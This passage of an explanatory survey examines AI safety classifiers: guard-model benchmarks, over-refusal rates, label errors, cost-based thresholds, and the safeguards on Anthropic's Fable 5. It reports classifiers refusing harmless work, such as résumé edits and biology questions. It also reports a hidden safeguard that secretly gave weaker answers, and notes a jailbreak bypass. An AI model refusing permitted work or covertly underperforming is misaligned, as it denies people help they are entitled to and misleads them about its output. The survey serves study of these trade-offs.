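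| Classifier | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% |

These figures measure accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts together, and the mix differs between the two sets. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the new ones. However, the totals Young reports imply that Qwen3Guard detected 90% or 91% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones. The different mix therefore does not explain the fall, and neither does the small number of new prompts, which adds a margin of error of about 8 points.

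Young suggests that some classifiers may have been trained on the public prompts, but acknowledges that the results can't prove it. A classifier could also have learned the typical wording of public prompts without having seen these particular ones. Or the new prompts may be harder, because many of them give a request a plausible professional setting, while the public ones mostly state the harm openly.

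Some of the new prompts may also be harmful only under Young's definition. One published example is a question that a genuine supplier could ask about access to a customer's database. The annotators agreed closely on the labels, with a kappa of 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement), but people can agree that a model should refuse a question that a classifier's own policy allows.

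*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) provides better evidence about unfamiliar data. Fomin trained probes on 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 on test prompts from the same datasets as its training prompts. AUROC fell to 0.912 when Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested the probe on it. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

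Many of these datasets contained only one label, so a probe could predict the label by recognising the source. A separate classifier identified the source correctly 96.6% of the time. But datasets with both labels also had large gaps. On six datasets with their own test sets, accuracy was 1.2 to 25.4 points lower when the probe had never trained on that dataset. Differences in difficulty cannot easily explain this, because both tests draw on the same source. Memorisation is also an unlikely explanation, because the probe had not trained on the test prompts in either case.

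Fomin's results make it likely that familiar wording accounts for some of the fall in Young's study. They don't show how much, because Fomin tested newly trained probes instead of finished products, and AUROC and accuracy are not directly comparable. To explain the size of Qwen3Guard's fall, researchers would need to reword the public prompts without changing what they ask, and state the new requests plainly. If detection fell on the reworded public prompts, wording or memory would be responsible. If the classifier still missed the plainly stated new requests, it would be applying a different policy or failing to recognise the harm. Matched harmless prompts would show whether a classifier that caught more of the new prompts was simply flagging professional settings.

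A small gap between the two sets is a doubtful reason to recommend a classifier, because random guessing would produce no gap. Young recommends classifiers such as Granite Guardian 3.2 5B on this basis, but that model correctly classified only half of the harmful prompts and two thirds of the harmless ones, and in 11.1% of cases it answered the prompt instead of classifying it.

Young also tested each of five classifiers with seven instruction templates, which specify how the classifier should judge a prompt. ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% and was highest with a template meant for Prompt Guard. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only 1.0 point. This may be mostly random variation, since accuracy with a classifier's own template differed from the main results by up to 0.8 points.

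A poor template can therefore make a classifier look much worse than it is. Young proposes that stability across templates may indicate how well a classifier handles new prompts, but Qwen3Guard, the most stable of the five, had the largest fall on new prompts.

### Harmless prompts with alarming words

Over-refusal sets test whether a classifier reacts to vocabulary. XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones (*PL-Guard*, 2026). The unsafe prompts let testers check that a classifier with few false alarms still detects harm. OR-Bench and PHTest are also over-refusal sets. OR-Bench is larger than XSTest, and PHTest includes questions like how to kill a mosquito.

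In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) ran current classifiers on PHTest and six other datasets that contain both safe and unsafe text. LLaDA-Guard is their own classifier.

| Classifier | Harmless PHTest prompts flagged | Average F1 on the six other sets |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 27B | 2.0% | 35.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5.2% | 78.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 6.8% | 75.8 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 12.1% | 84.9 |
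| Qwen3Guard 8B | 19.8% | 82.8 |
| WildGuard 7B | 23.0% | 84.8 |

ShieldGemma has the fewest false alarms here, but its low F1 suggests that it flags too few prompts overall. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the 300 plain harmless prompts in BELLS-O but about a fifth of these dangerous-sounding ones. This suggests that a classifier's false-positive rate on everyday questions is a poor guide to how it treats harmless questions that sound dangerous.

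Some newer classifiers flag fewer safe prompts. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports that its classifier, LR-Guard, flagged 4.00% of the safe XSTest prompts, or 10 of 250. *PGuard* (2026) reports an average rate of 6.12% on XSTest and OR-Bench for its best version, 13.63% to 15.35% for other versions, and 22.41% for a competitor called SIREN. On harmless text from real traffic, the PGuard versions flagged an average of 3.69% to 5.05% of queries, which would still mean many mistaken refusals if every flag blocked an answer.

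NotInject applies the same idea to prompt injections. It has 339 harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026). *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) used the 113 prompts that have three such words each. Testers can vary the number of these words to see whether a classifier flags more prompts as the number rises. Lek and colleagues found this increase in Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and Granite Guardian, while LLaDA-Guard flagged none of the prompts.

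People rarely write prompts around a list of trigger words, so the NotInject results may not match ordinary use. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) points out that NotInject could understate how often detectors wrongly flag realistic prompts. It therefore also tested harmless prompts about security topics from public collections, and detectors wrongly flagged these too.

A classifier that raises few false alarms on these sets may still block harmless requests in wrappers, as results from the chat models trained on WildJailbreak showed.

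### Finding the words that change the score

Over-refusal sets show that vocabulary matters, but they don't show which words caused a particular flag. Lek and colleagues fed classifiers XSTest prompts from left to right, adding a tenth at a time, and recorded each classifier's score at every step. Several classifiers jumped from a low score to near certainty as soon as a phrase such as "credit card details" appeared. In one example, moving the phrase reversed the verdict.

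A sudden jump in the score may be justified, because part of a prompt can mean something different from the whole. "How do I kill" is a reasonable cause for concern until the word "mosquito" appears. The classifier is wrong if the score stays high after the rest of the sentence has shown that the request is harmless.

LLaDA-Guard tries to avoid such shortcuts by asking which label better explains the whole prompt. Its score is

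*s* = log *p*(prompt | unsafe) − log *p*(prompt | safe).

The model hides some of the words, estimates how probable they are under each label, and repeats this with other words hidden. A positive score means the prompt fits the "unsafe" label better. Every word contributes to the score, including any alarming one.

To find which words led to a flag, Lek and colleagues hid each word in turn and measured how much the score changed. They then had the model replace the most influential words with safer ones. Qwen3Guard, used as the judge, classified an average of 60.7% of the unsafe prompts as safe after the replacements. The method therefore often found words that affected a second classifier's output, but this is weaker evidence that those words were the harmful part, because Qwen3Guard also reacts to harmless vocabulary.

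Removing one word at a time can miss evidence that appears twice. If a prompt contains both "poison" and "toxin", removing either one may leave the score unchanged, even though the classifier depends on at least one of them. Removing words also produces odd sentences, which may themselves affect the score. Testers can reduce both problems by replacing whole phrases with natural alternatives, so that the original and edited prompts form a matched pair.

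Probes allow a different kind of attribution. Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses a model's activations as a long list of features, most of them inactive for any one prompt. A feature's contribution to a flag is its strength *z* times its weight *w*. Fomin multiplied this by a third number, *r*, the lowest share of the weight that remained when any one dataset was missing from the training data:

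influence = *z* · *w* · *r*.

A feature with strength 2 and weight 1.5 would contribute 3. If leaving out one dataset cut the weight to 0.3, *r* would be 0.2 and the influence only 0.6, which suggests that the feature mostly helps the probe recognise that dataset. Between 28% and 44% of the most important features were such shortcuts, depending on the model. The correction explains a flag better, but it doesn't stop the probe from using the shortcut.

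### When the label is wrong

All of these tests depend on correct labels. Zaratiana and colleagues read a selection of GLiGuard's apparent errors on five benchmarks and concluded that a substantial share came from debatable labels. Some prompts labelled "safe" were requests for a hit man or the size of a fatal dose. The prompts labelled "unsafe" included a question about why squids can't attend university and a request for the driving licence number of the fictional character Frodo Baggins.

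Other labels made sense only in context. "Are you doing well today?" was labelled "unsafe" because the annotators had judged the whole conversation it came from, but GLiGuard received only that line.

Zaratiana and colleagues also found genuine errors. GLiGuard flagged a request for marketing help because it began with a familiar jailbreak phrase, and it missed some harmful requests inside long fictional stories. But they give no counts and were judging their own classifier, so their analysis can't establish what proportion of the apparent errors were real.

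A large share of a classifier's apparent errors can come from wrong labels. Suppose 5% of the labels in a set of 1,000 prompts are wrong, and a classifier judges 98% of the prompts correctly, whether or not their labels are correct. It will disagree with 68 labels, and 49 of those labels will be wrong. The share of apparent errors that come from wrong labels grows as the classifier improves.

Checking only the prompts where the classifier and the label disagree can bias the result, because every correction then favours the classifier. In the example, the audit would miss only one prompt where both were wrong. It would miss more if the classifier had learned from similar annotators and picked up their mistakes.

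*CourtGuard* (2026) describes a stricter audit, in which a label changed only if all three reviewers agreed. It reports changes to 14.67% of labels in the BeaverTails dataset and 14.44% in ToxicChat. But the audit focused on text where CourtGuard's own model disagreed with the label, and the reviewers were judging that model's reasoning. Reviewers who checked a random sample without seeing any classifier's verdict would give a fairer estimate of how many labels are wrong.

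Wrong labels also distort the content effect. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), a study of benchmarks that combine text and images, shows that swapping the labels in a random fraction ε of pairs multiplies a measured contrast by 1 − 2ε. The same calculation applies to *d* − *b*, so if 10% of the pairs had swapped labels, Q's content effect would appear to be 67 points instead of 84. Random swaps can hide a real effect but don't, on average, create one. Errors that depend on the wrapper are more dangerous, because if annotators tend to call anything in a jailbreak template harmful, a classifier that does the same will look accurate.

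Some labels remain disputed even after every clear mistake has been corrected. GLiGuard passed certain first-person accounts of accidents and past self-harm that are labelled unsafe in the OpenAI moderation set. Zaratiana and colleagues consider this defensible because the writers describe what happened to them and don't ask for harmful instructions. Another audit would not settle whether such accounts are unsafe, because that depends on the policy's purpose.

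## How ambiguous and clearly harmful requests are treated differently

The accounts of past self-harm that GLiGuard passed are hard to label because people disagree about the policy. With other prompts, the difficulty is that the classifier lacks information. For example, a program's owner and a thief could use exactly the same words to ask a model to search the program for security holes. An operator loses nothing by refusing a plain request for a nerve agent, but refusing the security check denies legitimate help if the owner sent the request. The operator therefore has to decide how much doubt to accept.

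### Three sources of ambiguity

In the security check, the user's intent is unknown. Even a classifier that interpreted the prompt perfectly couldn't determine who sent it, so the operator needs evidence from outside the prompt, such as verification of the user's identity.

Dual-use topics are risky even when the user is honest. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Similarly, the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom. A good answer to a vaccine researcher could also help a weapon maker. The level of detail matters, since an explanation of how live vaccines work is much less dangerous than a laboratory protocol.

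Text that the classifier can't read, such as a soup recipe in an unfamiliar cipher, differs from an ambiguous request because its meaning may be clear, and a stronger model might decode it at once. Anthropic's 2025 instruction for such cases is to err on the side of caution.

Wrappers can create any of these doubts. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. If an operator treats ambiguous requests more leniently than clearly harmful ones, people have a reason to make harmful requests ambiguous.

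### When a flag is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that a prompt is harmful, *C*_fp the cost of flagging a harmless prompt and *C*_fn the cost of missing a harmful one. Suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the prompt then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*_fp, and passing it has an expected cost of *p* *C*_fn. Flagging is cheaper when

*p* *C*_fn > (1 − *p*) *C*_fp,

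which rearranges to

*p* > *C*_fp / (*C*_fp + *C*_fn).

The threshold depends only on how much worse a miss is than a wrong flag:

| Cost of a miss, with a wrong flag as 1 | Flag when the probability of harm exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 99 | 1% |
| 9,999 | 0.01% |

A clearly harmful request exceeds all of these thresholds, so its treatment hardly depends on how bad it would be to wrongly answer or wrongly flag it. For ambiguous requests, the decision depends on how bad each of these mistakes would be. If 2% of the people who ask a certain question about locks want to burgle a house, and 2% of those who ask a certain question about pathogens want to make a weapon, the operator could reasonably answer the question about locks and flag the one about pathogens, even though malicious intent is equally likely in both cases.

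*C*_fn should count only the harm that the answer adds. If a library book or a weaker model gives the same information, failing to block the request adds little harm, however alarming the subject.

The classifier's score is also not the same as *p*. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, and its scores are accurate probabilities for that mixture. In real traffic, only 1 prompt in 10,000 is harmful. If the two groups otherwise resemble the training examples, the odds of harm for a prompt with score *s* are

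[*s* / (1 − *s*)] × (1 / 9,999).

A score of 0.99 then means odds of 99 to 9,999, or about a 1% probability, that the prompt is harmful. An operator who wants to flag prompts with at least a 1% chance of being harmful should set the threshold at 0.99. A threshold of 0.01 would flag even prompts with about a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful.

### Correct and wrong flags when harm is rare

Suppose 100 of a million prompts are harmful. A classifier that detects 95% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flags 0.38% of the other 999,900 would produce 95 correct flags and about 3,800 wrong ones, so only about 1 flag in 41 would be correct.

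These rates come from the tests of Constitutional Classifiers, where they measured slightly different things. The 95% was the share of jailbreak attempts the whole guarded system blocked, including those the model itself refused. The 0.38% was the rise in refusals on ordinary traffic when Sharma and colleagues added both classifiers.

Wrongly flagging 3,800 prompts to catch 95 harmful ones is worthwhile if missing a harmful prompt is more than 40 times as bad as a wrong flag. That ratio is an average over all flags, and prompts that score just above the threshold are less likely to be harmful than those far above it. Suppose the 2,000 lowest-scoring flags include only 5 harmful prompts. Those flags are worthwhile only if a miss is at least 399 times as bad as a wrong flag, whereas the ratio for the other 1,895 is only about 20. An operator should therefore judge a threshold by the prompts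 that score close to it, rather than by the average over all flags.

Reducing false positives also makes each flag more likely to be correct. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, the same classifier would raise about 500 false flags, and roughly 1 flag in 6 would be correct. A person could review that many, but blocking a user's account because of one flag would still be a mistake about five times out of six.

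### How Constitutional Classifiers set their thresholds

Sharma and colleagues did not put a price on a chemical attack. They limited the false positives that they would accept, tried different pairs of thresholds for the input and output classifiers, and chose the pair that detected the most jailbreaks within these limits:

- Refusals of multi-turn WildChat conversations could rise by no more than 0.5 percentage points.
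- The system could wrongly refuse no more than 5% of single-turn WildChat prompts.
- Refusals on OR-Bench, the over-refusal set, could rise by no more than 5 points.

A limit like this still implies a judgement about how bad a missed attack is compared with a wrong refusal. If lowering the threshold one more step would catch one more attack but wrongly refuse 1,000 more requests, an operator who declines to lower it is treating one missed attack as less bad than 1,000 wrong refusals.

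The first prototype had a refusal rate of about 44% on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. At that rate, it would wrongly refuse 440,000 of every million harmless prompts. An improved version with the same constitution had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%. The later system, which covered only chemical weapons, refused about 19 more of 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. Its narrower policy may explain some of this last improvement.

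The average hides large differences between subjects:

| Harmless test material | Effect of the later system |
|---|---|
| Random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 points more refusals |
| Chemistry questions from WildChat users | 3.4 points more refusals |
| Chemistry in MMLU, a set of school and college exam questions | 1.50% flagged |
| Chemistry in GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions | 26.05% flagged |

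Claude alone had already refused 3.6% of the WildChat chemistry questions, so the classifiers nearly doubled the refusals on them.

### Why expert questions suffer most

Sharma and colleagues suggest that judging advanced technical questions takes more subject knowledge than the classifier has. A question about why onions turn sweet when they brown doesn't resemble a request for a weapon, but a graduate-level question about a reaction may differ from a forbidden one only in the compound, and telling them apart requires knowing what the compound is for. The researchers also found that larger classifiers generally had fewer false positives on both exam sets than smaller ones that stopped attacks equally well. This supports their explanation and suggests that the problem will shrink as classifiers improve.

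Even a classifier that accurately estimates the probability of harmful intent would probably flag honest experts more often than other honest users. A larger share of advanced questions than of everyday ones may come from people with harmful aims, and answers to advanced questions would help those people more. Both are reasons to flag advanced questions more often.

The way operators choose thresholds also disadvantages experts. If graduate-level chemistry made up 1% of traffic, flagging 26% of it would add only 0.26 points to the overall refusal rate. That is within the 0.5-point limit for multi-turn conversations, so a classifier could meet the limit and still flag about a quarter of chemists' requests. A separate limit for each field would protect chemists.

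The 26.05% figure comes from GPQA, a set of difficult exam questions that most chemists rarely send to a chatbot, so it does not measure how often working chemists' requests were refused.

Classifiers that use less compute may wrongly flag more scientific requests. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe stopped almost as many jailbreaks as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but flagged more harmless scientific requests. In their final system, the probe alone can't cause a refusal.

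### A label between safe and unsafe

A classifier that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" gives the operator no way to treat doubtful prompts differently. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) adds a third label, "Controversial", for content whose harm depends on context or the application. An operator can treat controversial prompts as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode).

Few training examples were labelled "Controversial", so the researchers used disagreements between models to assign the label. They had noticed that the mix of safe and unsafe training examples affects how permissive a classifier becomes. Doubling the share of safe examples, for instance, moved some borderline prompts from "unsafe" to "safe". They split their data into two halves, trained a strict model and a loose model on each half, and used them to label the other half. When the two models disagreed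 on an example, it was labelled "Controversial". The report is inconsistent about which mix produced the strict model, so other developers would have to work that out.

This method finds examples near the boundary between safe and unsafe, but it doesn't show why they are there. People may disagree about the policy, the sender's intent may be unclear, or the models may have misclassified the text. An operator who sees the label "Controversial" therefore doesn't know whether to check the user's identity, give a less detailed answer or run a stronger classifier.

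The choice of mode had a large effect on the F1 scores of the 8-billion-parameter version:

| English prompt test set | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI moderation set | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| WildGuard's test set | 88.9 | 85.6 |
| Average | 86.2 | 86.3 |

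The Qwen Team reports an average of 90.0, but this figure uses the better mode for each test set. When either mode is used for every test set, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of a competitor, PolyGuard. The higher figure is still useful to an operator who knows which policy to apply and can choose the mode that matches. The differences between the two modes show how much a classifier's apparent accuracy depends on what a test's annotators counted as harmful.

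BELLS leaves its 330 borderline prompts out of the overall score, which avoids treating disputed labels as correct. However, a classifier could flag all of these prompts or none of them without changing its overall score.

### Partial answers

OpenAI introduced a training method called safe-completions with GPT-5 in August 2025. It had previously trained its models to decide from the prompt whether to help fully or refuse. The new method instead scores the answer, penalising answers that break the safety policy according to the severity of the violation and rewarding other answers for being helpful. A refusal can also earn a reward if it offers a useful and safe alternative.

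Safe-completions suit dual-use subjects, where much of the risk depends on how detailed the answer is. A student who asks about live vaccines could learn why a weakened pathogen produces immunity without receiving a protocol for growing one. OpenAI reported that safe-completions made its models more helpful and their remaining failures less severe.

Partial answers are less useful when the main problem is intent. A program's owner and an attacker both need to know exactly where its security holes are, so a vague answer would help neither. Someone could also request many partial answers and combine them, which is easier to notice by looking at the whole conversation.

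Safe-completions also depend on the guarded model behaving as trained. A jailbreak that changes this behaviour could make the model fully answer a harmful request, so developers still need a separate classifier.

### Sending flagged requests to a weaker model

Anthropic chose another alternative to refusal for Claude Fable 5, released to the public on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the model has classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, the use of a model's output to train a competing model. At launch, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answered any request that one of these classifiers flagged, and the user saw a notice.

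A fallback changes the cost calculation. Suppose that an operator assigns these invented costs:

| Response | Cost if the request is harmless | Cost if the request is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| The stronger model answers | 0 | 1,000 |
| The weaker model answers | 1 | 100 |
| The system refuses | 5 | 0 |

If the operator could only answer or refuse, it should refuse when the probability of harm exceeds 5/1,005, or about 0.5%. If it can also use the weaker model, it should do so when the probability is between 1/901 (0.11%) and 4/104 (3.8%), and refuse only above that range. The operator should therefore flag more requests but refuse fewer. With two thresholds, it can send ambiguous requests to the weaker model and refuse only the clearly harmful ones.

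Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers block both ambiguous requests, such as finding vulnerabilities, and clearly harmful ones, such as building a chain of exploits. Opus, which has its own safeguards, may then answer an ambiguous request but refuse a clearly harmful one.

Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists attempts to extract the model's reasoning among the requests that the system blocks outright, with no fallback.

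### The safety margin and the complaints about it

Anthropic also set the cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that are probably benign. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier release. The margin is there partly to limit the damage from jailbreaks. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifier reaches requests in the margin, which are unlikely to be dangerous. In June, Anthropic believed that all the jailbreaks reported by then were of this minor kind.

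The margin for biology was so wide that the classifier in effect filtered by topic. Anthropic launched the model with nearly all biology requests blocked, including questions about symptoms and laboratory results. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI also uses a fast classifier to check whether content concerns biology, but only to decide whether to run a second classifier that takes more compute.

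Wrapping a dangerous biology request as ordinary research won't get it past a topic filter that blocks ordinary biology research too. However, such a filter barely distinguishes harmless payloads from harmful ones within its subject, so its content effect there is close to zero.

Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This rate can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of queries that the final Constitutional Classifiers system refused, because a session can contain many queries and Fable 5's policy covers far more subjects.

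Users soon complained. A news report, *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, lists a bug report about the model refusing to edit a security architect's résumé. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz objected that the classifiers treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". These complaints don't show how often the classifiers made such mistakes, but we would expect them if the classifiers react to a topic.

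The effect of a wrong flag also depended on how people used the model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's own apps automatically sent flagged prompts to Opus 4.8, while developers using the API got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback. Independent testers using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had to search its logs to see which model had answered.

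According to Anthropic's current help page, developers also pay for some requests that the system blocks before any output, including those the biology classifier flags. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, but it also applies to honest biologists whose requests the classifier flags. The checks cover files and search results as well as messages, so a user can trigger them with text that somebody else wrote.

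### Hidden and visible safeguards

As another safeguard, Fable 5 gave deliberately weaker answers, without telling users, when it detected requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building infrastructure to train large models. According to Goldman, Anthropic disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers and developers objected strongly, and within about a day Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible.

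Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic believed it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and have very few false positives. When it made the safeguard visible, a spokesperson warned that users might experience more false positives.

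The technical part of this argument is sound, because attackers can learn from visible blocks which prompts fail. This feedback was also suggested as the reason self-assessment performed poorly as a live block. A broader classifier can offset some of the advantage that attackers gain from it.

The argument leaves out that a hidden mistake harms the user more than a visible one. Someone who sees a refusal can rephrase the request, use another model or complain. Someone who gets a secretly weakened answer may build on it. Users also can't report false positives they don't know about, so the developer would have trouble confirming that they are rare. Hidden safeguards could therefore do more harm overall even if they make fewer mistakes.

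### Blocking a technique after a bypass

On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round its safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code to show how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone and restored access on 1 July.

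Anthropic gave other models the same tasks. Several less capable ones could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration. Judged by the harm it could cause, this miss was minor, because the answers added little to what people could already get elsewhere.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It acknowledged that the classifier also flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. The 99% figure covers only this technique and does not measure how the classifier handles others.

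This looks like a poor trade-off if *C*_fn includes only the harm attackers could do with the answers. For Anthropic, though, the bypass had also led to a suspension of almost three weeks, which affected every user. A company that expects a government to react to a minor bypass has reason to set a lower threshold than the direct harm alone would justify, and its users bear some of the burden.

As a remedy, Anthropic proposes a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would measure how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily people could find it. The Amazon technique would presumably score low on the first criterion. If governments accepted such a scale, developers would have less reason to treat every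 bypass as an emergency.

### Narrowing the blocked area

In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe permitted uses in more detail, then made new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, this cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic said users should see far fewer fallbacks on everyday health and educational questions, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design would still go to the weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5.

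Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the announcement of the next version, reports about 60% fewer interventions by the cybersecurity safeguards per Claude Code session. Part of this drop came from a policy change. Anthropic had previously classed searching for software vulnerabilities as ambiguous and blocked it, but allows it in Fable 5.1. The system still redirects requests to write exploits. The 60% figure therefore doesn't measure how much better the classifier has become at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

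The same caution applies to the biology figure. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but did not publish detection rates before and after the change.

More capable models, by contrast, call for a lower threshold for blocking. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because the model is more capable in cybersecurity. The safeguards still caused fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but they were more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. This fits the rule of setting the threshold by how much harm each kind of error causes, since a missed harmful request does more damage when the model can give more help.

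### Access for verified professionals

A developer can address unknown intent by verifying users. In an earlier safeguards document, Anthropic describes giving some users access to models without the classifiers' restrictions. It vets these users by hand, checking their organisation's legitimacy, their compliance with Anthropic's policies and their information security. Security matters because a thief could use a legitimate researcher's account.

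Suppose that 2% of all requests for help with a certain virology task are harmful. If vetting admits nearly every honest researcher but only 1 in 100 dishonest applicants, the harmful share of requests from vetted users falls to about 0.02%. An operator who considers missing a harmful request 999 times as bad as flagging a harmless one should flag any request with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful. The operator should therefore flag the request if it comes from the general public but answer the identical request from a vetted user.

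Anyone can write "I am a virologist" in a prompt, so the claim isn't evidence of who the user is, whereas a verified account is evidence because it is hard for a dishonest person to get.

Anthropic now has separate programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. The life sciences programme gives professionals access to Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 but with safeguards designed for their research. Its other safeguards stay in place. At the time of the announcement, the cybersecurity programme offered reduced safeguards on weaker models, with Mythos models to follow, and Anthropic said that only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1.

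Students, independent researchers and scientists in other countries may do equally legitimate work but have no way to prove it. Vetting also takes time, which is a problem for someone who needs help responding to an attack on their network today. These people still depend on the quality of the general classifier.

### Caution and its cost to legitimate users

Anthropic's case for wide margins is strongest in biology. In its assessments, Anthropic found that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor substantial help unavailable elsewhere, and the harm from a biological weapon could be enormous. Anthropic also argues that it would otherwise have had to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while it improved the classifier. Users in other fields gained from the earlier release, and biologists could still get answers from a weaker model.

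The cost rule supports this reasoning, but it can also justify flagging almost any request. If an operator considers one missed harmful request as bad as ten million wrong flags, it should flag any request with more than about a one in ten million chance of being harmful, which might include most biology questions. Nobody can estimate precisely how much harm a biological attack would do, or the chance that one answer would lead to it. The rule is only as reliable as these two guesses, and an operator who makes them alone has good reason to exaggerate both after a public embarrassment.

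Wrongly flagging a request can also do much more than briefly annoy the user. If the request goes to a weaker model, a worse answer matters little to someone editing a résumé, but the harm may be serious if the model misses a vulnerability that an attacker finds a week later, or delays work on a treatment. The experts who get the most false positives are often those for whom each one is most harmful, so an average refusal rate understates the damage.

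For this reason, the same margin is harder to justify in cybersecurity. Defenders need to find vulnerabilities before attackers do, and other models could already find those in the Amazon report. Blocking this work on Fable 5 did little to stop attackers and kept a better tool from many defenders. Anthropic later let Fable 5.1 search for vulnerabilities while still redirecting requests to exploit them, which is a more sensible policy.
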